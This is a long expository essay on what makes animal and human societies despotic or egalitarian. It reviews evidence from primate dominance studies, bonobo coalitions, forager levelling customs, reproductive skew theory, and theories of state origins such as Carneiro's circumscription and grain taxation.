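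Steepness is a poor measure of despotism. Spicher and colleagues found that, across 156 records of who beat whom in 38 species, estimated steepness rose with the number of interactions observers had recorded. When they halved every count in eight chimpanzee records, leaving the proportions unchanged, the estimate fell in seven. A well-studied species can therefore look more despotic than a little-studied one that behaves the same way.

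A species' grade also doesn't reliably predict how its members behave around food. *Dominance style only partially predicts differences in neophobia and social tolerance* describes an experiment in which researchers offered familiar and new foods to 131 wild macaques of four species. Tolerance over food was higher in the more despotic species, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. In all four species, higher-ranking animals were more likely to get food. The experiment covered only one group of each species, so the differences may have been between groups rather than species.

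### Can fiercer fights alone make a society despotic?

Thierry thought that the traits of despotic macaques occur together because they all follow from intense aggression and strong favouritism towards relatives. Hemelrijk used her simulation to test whether intense aggression alone could produce these traits. Her virtual animals have no relatives to favour. They stay near one another, and when two come very close, one may attack.

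Each animal has a dominance value, D. When animal i attacks animal j, its chance of winning is

Dᵢ / (Dᵢ + Dⱼ)

After the fight, the winner's value rises and the loser's falls by the same amount, which is

(1 − the winner's chance of winning) × S

Hemelrijk calls S the intensity of aggression. She set it at 0.8 for females and 1.0 for males in a "fierce" species, and at 0.1 and 0.2 in a "mild" one.

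Two females start with a value of 8 each, so each has an even chance of winning. In the fierce species, the winner rises by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, to 8.4, and the loser falls to 7.6. The winner's chance in a rematch is then 52.5%, compared with 50.3% in the mild species. Unexpected results change the values more than expected ones. If a fierce female with a value of 4 beats one with a value of 12, both values change by 0.6, compared with 0.2 if the stronger female wins.

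Over many fights, differences in rank widen in the fierce species, and some animals become habitual losers. They keep fleeing, so they end up at the edge of the group and the dominants in the middle, although no animal prefers the middle. The animals are farther apart on average, so they meet and attack each other less often. Each animal also imagines a fight before attacking and holds back if it loses the imagined fight, so attacks in the fierce species are mostly one-sided.

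Changing S alone produced 13 differences between the two virtual species. Six of them, including the lower rate of attack, could be checked against data comparing real despotic and egalitarian macaques, and all six matched.

The match for steepness is less impressive because S is defined as the effect of a fight on later fights, and a larger effect will spread the ranks. The spacing and the lower rate of attack are more informative because the rules do not directly require them. They show that natural selection need not have shaped each trait of a despotic species separately. But the simulation does not explain why fights are fiercer in rhesus than in Tonkean macaques, a question Hemelrijk left open.

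### Is food enough?

In 2012, Tim Clutton-Brock and Charles Janson argued that primatologists had tried to explain too much with food competition. They accepted that it can limit the size of female groups, but noted that species also differ in how fast they reproduce, which sex leaves the group it was born in, how closely group members are related and how males compete for mates. Many of these differences do not result from the distribution of food, and they affect how females treat one another.

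Andreas Koenig and colleagues offered a partial defence the next year. They found that species whose females fight more often do not have more one-sided relationships. Despotism differed most between major branches of the primate family tree, but within a branch, species varied more or less as the model predicts. On this view, the model can help explain why squirrel monkey species differ from one another, but not why macaques differ from lemurs.

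Narrowing the claim is reasonable, though macaques do not easily fit even the narrower version. Comparisons between species also cannot show whether a change in the environment would alter how a particular group behaves, but a hurricane allowed researchers to test this in rhesus macaques.

### Rhesus macaques after Hurricane Maria

About 1,500 rhesus macaques live on Cayo Santiago, a small island off Puerto Rico. In September 2017, Hurricane Maria destroyed 63% of the island's vegetation. Afterwards, nearly half of the daytime temperature readings in exposed places were above 40°C, and shaded places were 7°C cooler on average. In *Ecological disturbance alters the adaptive benefits of social ties*, Testard, Shergold and colleagues (2024) expected more aggression because shade had become scarce and rhesus macaques are among the most despotic primates.

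The monkeys instead became more tolerant. The team had records of 790 adults in seven groups, covering the five years on either side of the storm. The average monkey's score for being within two metres of another adult rose from 0.18 before the hurricane to 0.58 in the following year. The score then fell but stayed well above its old level for the rest of the study, and aggression remained lower than before. The population hardly changed in size, so crowding on the island as a whole cannot explain the change.

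Tolerance also became useful after the storm. A monkey with about 13 more companions than another then had a 43% lower risk of dying in a given period (95% confidence interval 14% to 60%). Before the storm, the number of companions had not predicted survival. Companionship on hot afternoons predicted survival better than companionship in the mornings, which suggests it helped by giving monkeys access to shade.

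Even in the cool of the morning, the monkeys were near one another almost twice as often after the storm as before it, often in the open. Testard and colleagues concluded that the monkeys had changed their relationships and were not just crowding into the remaining shade.

The result may be due to the fact that a patch of shade can cool as many monkeys as fit in it, whereas a fruit is gone once one monkey eats it. A dominant monkey would gain little by chasing others out of the shade, and running in the heat could be dangerous. If so, the result fits the socioecological model after all, because fights depend on whether holding a resource is worth the effort, not only on how scarce it is.

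Testard and colleagues suggest that the monkeys may have had to adapt partly because they could not leave the island. This is a counterexample to the idea that a lack of exit always favours harsh treatment. But the monkeys could not leave before the hurricane either, so confinement alone cannot explain the change. The study measured closeness and aggression, but not how steep the ranks were or how breeding was divided, so dominants may have tolerated company without giving up any of their share of breeding. In an NPR report (Daniel, 2024), the biologist Jorg Massen warned that "we shouldn't overestimate" how flexible the animals are.

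### Do more rivals weaken a top male?

Skew theory has explained differences between species better than differences between groups, so a comparison across primate species should suit it. *Comparative tests of reproductive skew in male primates* (Kutsukake and Nunn, 2006) compiles 84 studies of mating in 31 species that live in groups with several males.

The tug-of-war model predicts that a top male should lose control over mating as rivals become more numerous or as more females are fertile at once. The concession model predicts high skew in species whose males stay in the group they were born in, because those males have little chance of breeding elsewhere and are often related to one another.

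Mating was less skewed in groups with more males, which Kutsukake and Nunn took as support for the tug-of-war model. Skew did not depend on whether males leave their birth group or on how much the females' fertile periods overlap. The dispersal result is only weak evidence against the concession model, because the team had to use a simple classification of dispersal instead of measuring relatedness or outside options.

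The effect of rivals is also doubtful. One of the team's measures, the top male's share of matings, would fall from 50% in a group of two males to 10% in a group of ten if all males mated equally, even with no change in anyone's control. Nonacs' B, which corrects for chance, was not related to any of the factors, though the team could calculate it for only 22 species. The effect also disappeared in Ross and colleagues' reanalysis with M.

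Matings can also be a misleading guide to paternity, as they are in bonobos. Ostner, Nunn and Schülke (2008), in *Female reproductive synchrony predicts skewed paternity across primates*, therefore measured skew by paternity. Skew was lower where more females were fertile at the same time and where groups contained more males, and the females' timing explained more of the variation. They also proposed that a top male might concede paternity to other males in return for help against outside males, which would lower skew in groups under threat from outsiders, but the data did not support this. There is therefore better evidence that top male primates lose control over paternity than that they concede it.

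### When do females have power over males?

In *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies*, Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues (2025) used data from 253 studies of 121 species to test biologists' long-held assumption that males dominate females in most primates. Nearly half of all contests were between a male and a female. They called dominance strict if one sex won more than 90% of these contests.

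| Pattern | Populations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Males nearly always win | 25 | 17% |
| Females nearly always win | 20 | 13% |
| Neither sex nearly always wins | 106 | 70% |

The relative size of males and females affects which sex wins contests between them, but not in simple proportion. Where the sexes have similar body and canine size, females win a median of 84% of contests. Where males are moderately larger, either sex may win more often, and males' share of wins rises quickly once they are more than 50% heavier.

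Females also do better where males cannot easily monopolise them. Strict female dominance occurred in 53% of monogamous populations and in none of the polygynous ones, in which one male mates with several females. It was more common in species that live in trees, where a female has more ways to escape a male without leaving the group. Females also have leverage when males need their cooperation to mate. Huchard and colleagues found that females had more power where fewer of them were fertile at once. Scarcity might make each fertile female more valuable to males, although this result could also reflect differences in group size.

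These are separate correlations, and many of the factors occur together, so the analysis cannot show how much each one contributes. Tree-dwelling species, for example, may also have males and females of similar size.

Hemelrijk's simulation also suggested that females should be more powerful in groups with a higher proportion of males, because males lose many fights to other males and, in the fierce species, some of them fall below the strongest females. *Female Dominance over Males in Primates* reported this pattern across primates and within macaques. Huchard and colleagues also found that female power increased with the proportion of males. However, it did not consistently increase with the number of males or with the share of fighting that was between males, as it should if this explanation is right.

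### Coalitions of female bonobos

Weaker animals can also resist by joining forces. Bonobos are a useful case because females often outrank males, even though males are larger. Females usually leave their birth group, so most of their allies are not relatives.

*Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combined records from six wild communities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Females won 61% of 1,786 conflicts with males. The average female outranked about 70% of the males in her community, but every community had a male in the top rank in at least some years.

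Females' power over males varied greatly even between neighbouring communities. At Kokolopori, females in Kokoalongo won 98% of their conflicts with males in 2020, while those in Ekalakala won 18% in 2016. Females in Kokoalongo formed a coalition about every 11 days, compared with every 125 days in Ekalakala. Across the communities with suitable records, 85% of female coalitions attacked males.

Females won more conflicts with males in the communities and years in which they formed more coalitions. Neither the proportion of males (P = 0.997) nor the share of days on which several females showed signs of fertility had a detectable effect. But the evidence for coalitions comes from only 15 yearly records in five communities. The relationship was significant in one statistical model (P < 0.001) but fell just short of significance in a model that allowed its strength to differ between communities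 (P = 0.059).

It is also uncertain whether coalitions give females power, or whether females who already outrank most males find it safer to attack them together. An experiment would be difficult, but records from before and after a change in coalition partners could help distinguish these explanations.

Huchard and colleagues found no sign that females have more power in species where they form coalitions. This doesn't contradict the bonobo result. Classifying species by whether females form coalitions ignores how often they do so, and that rate differed almost twentyfold between bonobo communities. Coalitions may also be an unusual route to power that matters mainly where females lack other advantages, such as being as large as males.

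A coalition can work without causing many injuries. Surbeck and colleagues observed or suspected injuries in only two of 57 female coalitions against males in two communities over about three years. Males sometimes stayed away from the rest of the community for days or weeks after an attack, so their ability to leave may help keep conflicts from escalating.

Males remain unequal to one another even where females have power over them. The most successful male bonobos sire a larger share of the young than the most successful male chimpanzees do, and high-ranking mothers may be part of the reason. In two of the bonobo communities, and possibly a third, the top male's mother lived alongside him. Surbeck and colleagues suggest that mothers may be better able to help their adult sons compete for mates when females rank above males.

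## How far did human foragers keep one another equal?

Female bonobos can outrank larger males by forming coalitions. Human foragers, who live by hunting and gathering, may have taken this much further, as the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999). Boehm, who had also studied wild chimpanzees, thought that people are as inclined as the other African apes to form dominance hierarchies. He argued that small nomadic bands nonetheless have no rulers because their ordinary members combine to dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy. The idea concerns everyday power among the heads of households, most of them men, not how breeding is divided within the group.

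Nomads carry everything they own, so they cannot accumulate wealth and use it to rule others. Hawkes points out in *Hunting and the Evolution of Egalitarian Societies* that this simpler explanation for their equality cannot be enough, because all the great apes have male dominance hierarchies without any wealth.

Jean Briggs, another anthropologist, saw a band restrain one of its members in the 1960s. She was living with the Utku, a group of fewer than three dozen Inuit in northern Canada, as the adopted daughter of an unusually forceful man named Inuttiaq. People feared him because he never lost his temper, and they thought such a man could kill if he ever did. Inuttiaq led the band's church services, and at certain points he told the congregation to stand. People obeyed at first, but more and more of them ignored him until most did, and he stopped giving the order. He could still give orders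 to his wife and younger kinsmen, because the band considered that none of its business.

Boehm thinks the Utku cared less about standing up in church than about where such orders might lead. They may also just have disliked standing. Either way, the case shows how a small group can deny authority to a man its members fear individually, without anyone having to confront him.

If ridicule and disobedience fail, a band may shun the offender, expel him or move away without him. Geronimo's Apache followers left him when his policies became almost suicidal. As a last resort, a band may kill the offender. Inuit bands usually chose one of his kinsmen to do this, which made revenge by his family less likely.

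Boehm searched anthropologists' accounts of particular peoples for cases like these and found a few dozen usable reports. He looked for the best descriptions rather than a random sample, so his survey shows that people on several continents use these sanctions, but not how often the sanctions work. One shaman in Greenland had killed repeatedly and was still intimidating his band at the end of the written record. Boehm guessed that the band eventually dealt with him.

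### Weapons, other camps and meat

P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies* quotes at length from a 1982 paper by James Woodburn, who worked with the Hadza of Tanzania. Woodburn wrote that even a strong man is vulnerable in such societies, because every man has hunting weapons that can kill people as well as game. A Hadza man who makes enemies risks being shot in his sleep or ambushed while hunting alone, and he has no effective protection against an ambush. In skew theory's terms, weapons raise a weaker man's chance of winning a fight, so a dominant would have to offer him a larger peace incentive.

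Weapons also make it easier to attack as a group. Summers describes Paul Bingham's argument that spears and arrows let many people attack one man at once, which makes each attacker less likely to be hurt. Suppose that getting rid of a bully is worth 1 to each of ten men, and that he will wound one attacker, who loses 5. Someone who attacks alone can expect 1 − 5 = −4. If all ten attack, each can expect 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. But a man who stays at home while the other nine attack gets the full 1, so weapons alone do not guarantee a coalition. Ridicule and disobedience carry much less risk for each person, which may be why foragers usually try them first.

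The bully also has weapons. When some !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari Desert in southern Africa, killed a repeat murderer, they did it so clumsily that other people were killed or injured.

A !Kung who dislikes a camp can also leave it. About 13% of the !Kung move permanently to another camp each year, and another 35% divide their time equally among two or three camps. Anyone with a relative or in-law in another area can live there and share its food and water. In the concession model, a dominant must let an unrelated subordinate have at least as much as it would get elsewhere. A !Kung who leaves can live roughly as an ordinary member of the next camp, so a would-be ruler can take very little.

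Leaving was harder in the Arctic, where living alone meant almost certain death. Murderers and men who had stolen other men's wives sometimes formed their own colonies there. Boehm describes one where a man took the wives of two other colonists, taunted one husband and forbade the other to speak to his wife. The colonists had few other places to go, which may explain why he could dominate them for a time, but eventually one of the husbands and another man killed him.

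A few men kill most of the large animals, which could give them leverage over everyone else, but the !Kung have customs that prevent this. The owner of the first arrow to hit an animal distributes the meat, and because men often trade arrows, the owner may not have been on the hunt. A successful hunter is expected to say that he saw hardly anything, and the people who help him carry the meat complain that it is a pile of bones. A !Kung healer told the anthropologist Richard Lee that a young man who kills a lot of game starts to think of himself as a chief, so "we cool his heart and make him gentle."

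Even good hunters have unlucky periods when they depend on other people's kills. But Woodburn stressed that nobody in these societies depends on any particular person for food. If a hunter leaves, the band can eat meat from its other hunters, and the one who left can join another band. People therefore have a reason to share, but no individual has much leverage over the others.

### Foragers who settled down

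Hunting and gathering does not by itself make people equal. The Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest Coast lived in permanent villages, stored food, and had social classes and leaders with real authority. *The Lifeways of Hunter-Gatherers* (2013) describes men in Northwest Coast societies boasting of their exploits, status and power, whereas a !Kung hunter must not boast. Weapons cannot explain the difference, since hunters in unequal societies have them too.

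Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025) compared four African peoples in *Fiercely Egalitarian*. They coded 666 paragraphs of ethnography, 543 of which were relevant. The San include the !Kung. The Mbuti live in the forests of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the Okiek live in Kenya and Tanzania. The table gives the percentage of those 543 paragraphs that mention each practice.

| People | Relevant paragraphs | Moving between camps | Sharing and gifts | Enforcing social norms |
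|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 33 | 48% | 30% | 48% |
| San | 307 | 30% | 36% | 45% |
| Mbuti | 160 | 24% | 24% | 72% |
| Okiek | 43 | 5% | 19% | 30% |

These figures show what anthropologists wrote about, which may differ from what mattered most to the people they studied. The Okiek still make a useful contrast with the other three groups, where Thomson and colleagues found coalitions against domineering individuals. Okiek family lines own rights to certain products of the land, and men inherit beehives and livestock. Some Okiek became richer than others, but they had no chiefs with authority over the rest.

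The best evidence that mobility matters comes from !Kung who settled in one place. They developed central leaders and differences in wealth, according to research by Robert Hitchcock that Thomson and colleagues cite. Comparing settled and mobile groups of the same people removes many cultural differences. But the settled groups also stored food, shared it less widely and competed over territory, so the greater difficulty of leaving was only one of several changes.

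Settling down does not always produce rulers, either. The Tolowa and coastal Yurok of western North America lived in permanent villages and stored food, as the Kwakiutl did, yet they kept their leaders weak. So did many small farming societies. Being able to move makes it easier to escape a bully, but some people who could not move easily still kept their leaders in check, so the evidence supports the ability to resist better than the ability to leave as a condition for political equality. The evidence is weakest for the idea that would-be rulers hold back because they need their followers. Shared hunting creates that need, but the customs that go with it also keep hunters from gaining power, so the two effects are hard to separate.

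The evidence lacks a comparison of societies that differ in their ability to resist but are otherwise similar. Boehm called the change from egalitarian to hierarchical society a great mystery, and his theory does not explain why Kwakiutl commoners failed to put down their leaders when their neighbours succeeded.

### Is human breeding unusually equal?

Men who are political equals may still have different numbers of children. Ross, Hooper and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, measured this inequality using records on 80,223 people from 90 societies, including foragers, farmers and herders, and compared them with 49 other mammal species. They used the index M, which corrects for luck, and took its square root because some species have extremely high values.

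Reproduction was less unequal among men than among males of most other mammals, though still within the normal range for mammals. Women's skew was about average. The clearest contrast was between human societies where polygyny is an accepted norm and the 41 polygynous species. Male skew was 0.59 lower in the humans (89% credible interval 0.32 to 0.87), roughly the difference between a group of four whose members have 10, 1, 1 and 0 young and one whose members have 7, 3, 1 and 1.

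Male skew is fairly low even where custom allows polygyny, possibly because human children need a lot from both parents. If a man's land can feed only six children and one wife can bear six, a second wife will not give him more surviving children, and each of the two wives could raise only three. Men therefore gain less from extra wives, and women have less reason to marry a man who is already married. Among foragers, on average only 14% of married men have more than one wife.

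Social rules may also limit how many wives a man can have. Of the 25 foraging societies in the sample, 10 required monogamy, 13 tolerated polygyny but rarely practised it, and only two had it as a norm. Among 19 societies with more detailed marriage records, male skew was higher where more women shared a husband.

Monogamy makes breeding more equal only if most adults can find a partner and raise children. Among nonhuman mammals, male skew is at least as high in monogamous species as in polygynous ones, and female skew is much higher. Many of the monogamous species are cooperative breeders, in which most adults might not breed at all.

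Ross and colleagues expected male skew to be lower in human societies that required monogamy, but it was not significantly lower. They suggest that their marriage categories were too crude, because in many societies that allow polygyny, either few men have several wives or most men eventually do, and in neither case do men differ greatly in how many children they have over their lifetimes.

Skew was also about the same among foragers, farmers, herders and people in market economies, so the levelling customs of nomadic bands are unlikely to be the main reason for low human skew. Those customs may help to keep forager men's breeding fairly equal, but much of the low skew must come from something that people in very different economies share, such as the need for care from both parents or limits on marriage. Most of the records rely on people's own reports of their children, so children fathered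 outside marriage could distort the figures.

### Equal for whom, and for how long?

Claims about forager equality often leave out women. Woodburn limited his general statements to adult men, although he thought that women in the societies he described had far more independence than women in most others. Boehm noted that a man could have considerable authority over his wife and children in a band where no man could command another. When a visiting scientist asked whether the Ona of Tierra del Fuego had chiefs, an Ona man named Kankoat replied, "The men are all captains and all the women are sailors." A coalition of household heads can prevent any one man from ruling the others without limiting each man's authority over his own family.

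In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) found that supposedly egalitarian societies are often unequal in seven areas, including gender, leadership and reproduction. They propose calling a society egalitarian if most people in it can secure their own access to resources, status and autonomy. Foragers can meet this definition without valuing equality for its own sake. Someone who demands a share of the meat or leaves camp may simply be protecting his own interests. This makes forager politics easier to reconcile with skew theory, which also assumes that individuals resist or leave when doing so benefits them.

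Recent foragers may also be a poor guide to the distant past. Marlowe (2005) acknowledges that they may have survived as foragers only because farmers did not want their land. Many have long had contact with more powerful farming societies. Marlowe still considers them invaluable, because they provide the only direct observations of how people behave without agriculture. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, reject the common assumption that nearly everyone lived in small, mobile, egalitarian bands until about 12,000 years ago. They think anthropologists have underestimated how many early foragers were settled and had social ranks.

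The best-known egalitarian foragers are not typical even of recent foragers. Thomson and colleagues first searched records on 73 foraging cultures around the world. The 400 paragraphs they coded described hierarchy more often than equality. They then chose African groups, partly because these were among the most consistently egalitarian.

*Farewell to the ‘childhood of man’* proposes that foragers in the strongly seasonal climate of the last Ice Age deliberately switched between hierarchical and egalitarian organisation with the seasons. If so, they could have lived in egalitarian bands for part of the year and still left the finds from 40,000 to 10,000 years ago that archaeologists often interpret as signs of rank. They could also have accepted a leader for part of the year without giving him lasting power. But it is hard to tell from such finds how much authority anyone had, or whether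 it ended with the season.

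## Did the loss of exit produce despotic states?

A !Kung forager could escape a bully by moving to another camp, but a farmer in a desert valley might have nowhere to go. In *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, Carneiro (1970) argued that states first arose in places like that valley. He defined a state as a government that rules many communities and can tax them, draft their people for work or war, and enforce laws. Anthropologists call his explanation circumscription theory, because it describes populations circumscribed, or enclosed, by desert, sea, mountains or hostile neighbours, so that people cannot move away from a ruler.

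Carneiro, an American anthropologist, did not believe that villages would willingly give up their independence. He also doubted that farming automatically produces a surplus for rulers to live on. Most Amazonian farmers grew only what they needed, although several tribes grew much more once European settlers wanted to trade for food. He concluded that states must come from force. But people have fought wars in many places where no state emerged, so he looked for the conditions under which war produces one.

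### Peru and Amazonia

Even in the more crowded parts of the Amazon basin, villages were at least 10 or 15 miles apart. They often fought for revenge or prestige, or to capture women, but seldom over land, because there was plenty of it. A defeated village could move to another part of the forest and farm there about as well as before. The victors had no good way to stop it from leaving, so they did not try to collect tribute, and war scattered the villages and kept them independent.

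The coastal valleys of Peru are narrow strips of farmland between mountains, desert and sea. Carneiro thought that events there went as follows:

1. Villages grew and split until they had occupied all the land that was easy to farm.
2. People farmed more intensively and created new fields with terraces and irrigation, but the population grew faster than the supply of land.
3. Villages began to fight mainly over land.
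4. A defeated village could not flee. If the victors let it stay, it had to pay tribute, which meant growing more food than before, and it sometimes lost its independence altogether.
5. Chiefs who ruled several villages conquered one another until one of them ruled a whole valley. Later wars joined the valleys into kingdoms and finally into an empire.

Successful warriors became administrators and formed an upper class, while prisoners of war became servants and slaves.

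The fourth step applies the concession model to villages instead of animals. Suppose a village grows 100 sacks of food a year and could grow 95 in a new clearing. If a victor demands more than five sacks a year, the villagers will leave. If there is no other land, he can take everything beyond what they need to survive, even though his army is no stronger.

Carneiro acknowledged that he had inferred the Peruvian sequence. Chiefs ruled many villages along the Amazon, even though unbroken forest lay behind them. He argued that the river's floodplain was much better land than the forest, so people who lost it lost a great deal. He added that neighbours can enclose a village as effectively as a desert can. Among the Yanomamö of the Amazon rainforest, villages near the centre of the territory were closer together, fought more and had stronger headmen than those at the edge.

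These additions make the theory harder to refute, because most farming peoples have neighbours. Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev (2016), in *Circumscription Theory of the Origins of the State*, argue that nearly every group in the preindustrial world was enclosed in one way or the other. People have farmed the crowded New Guinea Highlands for five or six thousand years, yet no chiefdoms seem to have appeared there before modern times. Carneiro's theory also assumes that villages fight to subjugate their neighbours, so Zinkina and her colleagues checked how common such wars were in 166 societies.

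| Levels of government above the village | Societies | Societies that fought to subjugate people or territory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 1 (1%) |
| 1 | 43 | 5 (12%) |
| 2 | 22 | 9 (41%) |
| 3 | 18 | 11 (61%) |
| 4 | 11 | 9 (82%) |

Zinkina and colleagues conclude that wars of conquest are more a result of states and chiefdoms than a cause. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a village that conquers its neighbours and keeps ruling them gains a level of government above the village and so moves out of the first row. The New Guinea case is stronger evidence against the idea that enclosure and war produce rulers, because enclosure and frequent war lasted there for thousands of years and no rulers emerged.

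Carneiro later proposed that the first permanent chiefs were war leaders of allied villages who refused to give up their powers when the fighting stopped. Zinkina and colleagues think this version works without circumscription. But villagers who can move away can also abandon a war leader who stays in charge too long, as Geronimo's followers did, so circumscription could still help explain why some leaders kept their power.

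*Early State Formation*, a 2019 article that rejects Carneiro's whole theory, also argues that the earliest states in Mexico and China did not arise in the regions he named.

### Armour, armies and harems

Summers pointed out that Carneiro's theory closely parallels skew theory. He thought barriers to moving were necessary for despotism, but that other things mattered too. Parents can defend farmland and leave it to their children, so agriculture made high rank much more valuable to inherit.

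Farming also affected people's ability to resist. Rulers with stored food could train and equip a warrior class, and bronze weapons and armour were so expensive that few others could afford them. An untrained farmer had little chance against such a warrior, so rulers needed to offer farmers almost no peace incentive. On this account, inequality depends on who can get weapons, not on how advanced the weapons are. Iron ore was easier to find than the metals used to make bronze, and in parts of Europe inequality declined as iron weapons spread. But in early Iron Age China, the government monopolised iron production and inequality remained high.

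War also made rulers need their subjects. Summers describes the sociologist Stanislav Andreski's idea that inequality depends on the proportion of people who serve as soldiers. A ruler who can win with a few hundred knights can ignore the peasants, but one who needs a mass army must arm them and give them some reason to fight. Summers supports these ideas mostly with historical examples and notes that researchers have not examined the relative strength of elites and commoners in detail in many cultures.

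According to Summers, the anthropologist Laura Betzig compared accounts of many societies and found that despots also had more children. In societies with more levels of hierarchy, elites could more easily tax commoners and kill them without punishment, and powerful men used their position to have more children. In the ancient empires she studied, emperors had access to thousands of women and noblemen to hundreds.

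These numbers count women, not surviving children, and they describe only the top of society. If a million men in a country average two children each, a ruler with 500 children has fathered only 0.025% of the next generation. So extreme breeding by rulers is compatible with Ross and colleagues' finding that male skew was about the same among foragers and farmers.

An elite also cannot outbreed everyone else for long if all its children keep their rank. If nobles started as 1% of the population and left twice as many children as commoners, they would be 24% after five generations and the majority after seven, with too few peasants to feed them. *The economics of social stratification in premodern societies* (Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert, 2011) describes how real elites avoided this. Younger sons inherited nothing and lost rank, became celibate or died in war. Ottoman law required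 a new sultan to kill all his brothers.

### Why follow a leader in the first place?

Carneiro's theory leaves unexplained how the first ruler gained power. A leader who does not yet rule has no taxes to feed an army, and foragers were used to putting down men who tried to dominate them. One explanation is that people first accepted leaders because the leaders were useful.

*A theory of leadership in human cooperative groups* (Hooper, Kaplan and Boone, 2010) models work that benefits everyone in a group, such as digging a canal. Suppose each worker gives up 1 unit of benefit to produce 2 units, which the whole group shares equally. In a group of five, a worker gets back only 0.4 units from his own work, so he is better off idle. But each person gains 1 unit if all five work, and nothing if none of them do.

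Members can punish idlers themselves, but anyone who does so has to watch everybody else. With the costs in one of their examples, the first person to punish idlers benefits only in groups of up to 13. In larger groups, members may do better to pay a leader to keep watch. If he takes 30% of the benefit and everyone works, each member still gains 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. They would accept any tax below 50% if the alternative were no canal.

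That explains why people might want a leader, but a leader who can take 49% is already well on the way to being a despot. Powers and Lehmann (2014), in *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership and* *despotism*, asked what would stop him. They simulated 50 patches of land, each of which could at first support about 20 people. Children inherited their parents' attitudes, with occasional random changes. Three of these attitudes matter most:

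- whether a person prefers to have a leader
- what proportion of the surplus a person keeps when he is the leader
- how much a follower's child will let the leader take before moving to another patch.

As a group grows, coordination gets harder and the chance of producing a surplus falls, but it falls more slowly if the group has a leader. The next table shows the chances calculated from the model's equations when leaders help a lot and when they help little.

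| People in the group | With a leader | Without a leader, where leaders help a lot | Without a leader, where leaders help little |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 14% | 67% |
| 40 | 67% | 2% | 45% |
| 80 | 45% | Almost 0 | 20% |

In a group of 20, a leader who helps a lot can keep about 83% of the surplus before his followers can expect to do better without him, while a leader who helps little can keep only 18%. In the simulations, a preference for leaders spread without any use of force in the first case, but failed to spread in the second.

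What happened next depended on the surplus, which allowed groups to grow. People without a leader compete for space with those who have one. When very few people on a patch live without a leader, their average number of children is

2 / (1 + 0.03 × the number of people under the leader)

With 20 people under the leader, this value is 1.25, so the leaderless way of life can spread again and the hierarchy may collapse. With 80, it is 0.59 and the leaderless die out. The tipping point is about 33 people. So followers who welcomed a leader when the group was small have lost the option of living without one by the time the group is large.

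Followers could still move to another leader. When moving was safe, followers evolved to leave greedy leaders, so leaders evolved to share most of the surplus. When one in five migrants died on the way, followers tolerated greedier leaders, and leaders kept more. Leaders became even greedier as the danger increased. Followers accepted this "voluntarily" only in the sense that those who left did worse.

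Powers and Lehmann thus separate two kinds of exit: having no ruler, which growth makes impossible, and choosing a better one, which the danger of travel prevents. They model resistance in less detail. Followers never rebel, and their ability to resist appears only as a fixed limit on how many extra children a leader can gain from the surplus. When Powers and Lehmann raised that limit, leaders took more.

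Boehm noted that the evidence for any such account has a gap, because archaeologists can describe societies before and after the transition but not during it (quoted in Archaeology's *Model Suggests Benefits of Hierarchical Cultures*, 2014). In *Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures*, Bryden, Silverman and Powers (2022) look at how secure the leader's position is. They distinguish groups with no leader, groups whose leaders change, and groups with one long-term leader. They connect the shifts between these to inventions such as food storage and weapons, which let one person control large quantities of resources.

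### Deserts, grain and rivers

The economic historian Robert Allen argued in 1997 that the pharaohs of ancient Egypt could take a large surplus because the deserts along the Nile made it very hard for farmers to leave and because their crops were easy to store. The deserts make Egypt look like the ideal case for circumscription, but since Egypt had both features, we can't tell from Egypt alone whether the deserts mattered more than the storable crops.

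*The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2022) argues that grain farming gave rise to states because grain is easy to tax. Wheat ripens all at once and farmers have to store it, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry his share away. Cassava, a root crop, can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat it, and it rots soon after harvest. A farmer who lives on cassava can therefore escape taxes without leaving home. On this theory, states should form where grain yields much more than roots do, not simply wherever land is fertile.

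They tested this on records of more than 1,200 preindustrial societies. Rulers might have forced farmers to grow grain, which would also produce a correlation between grain and hierarchy, so they used estimates of potential yields to predict which crop each society would grow. Growing grain raised a society by about 1.2 levels on a five-level scale that runs from independent villages to large states. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2020), an earlier version of the paper, describes further tests, including one based on the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after Columbus. Hierarchy increased where the new crops gave grain a larger advantage, but not where they only made the land more productive.

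The evidence from the preindustrial societies is fragile. In a replication with the same main title, *The Origin of the State*, Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) obtained almost identical results from the same data and code. But when they capped the most extreme 3% of values for grain's advantage, the estimated effect fell by half and was no longer significant (P = 0.19). In some versions that accounted for climate, land productivity predicted hierarchy and grain did not. They did not re-examine the tests on ancient cities or crop exchange, so the theory does not depend entirely on the results they questioned.

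Grain and circumscription are compatible explanations, since a ruler needs both something to tax and people who stay to produce it. They fit less well with the idea that the first governments were useful. Allen later found evidence for that idea in southern Iraq, with Mattia Bertazzini and Leander Heldring, in *The Economic Origins of Government* (2023). When rivers there changed course and left fields dry, farmers needed canals that households could not easily build on their own, and their land offered a ruler less to take. Places that had lost their river were more likely to come under a state, build canals and pay tribute, whereas governments that began as a way of extracting food should have avoided them.

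This counts against Carneiro's claim that only force can create a state. It is less of a problem for Powers and Lehmann, who expect leadership to begin with projects such as irrigation and turn despotic later, once people depend on the canals. The river study is better evidence about why governments formed than about how harsh they became.

In the widest statistical comparison, published in 2022, Peter Turchin and colleagues used Seshat, a database of historical societies, to test 17 possible causes of the growth of large, complex societies. The best explanation combined more productive agriculture with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. This supports Carneiro's view that war was important, but neither factor measures whether people could leave. It also conflicts with Mayshar and colleagues, who deny that productive farming played such a role. Large states are not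 necessarily harsh, so the study does not directly test what makes rulers despotic.

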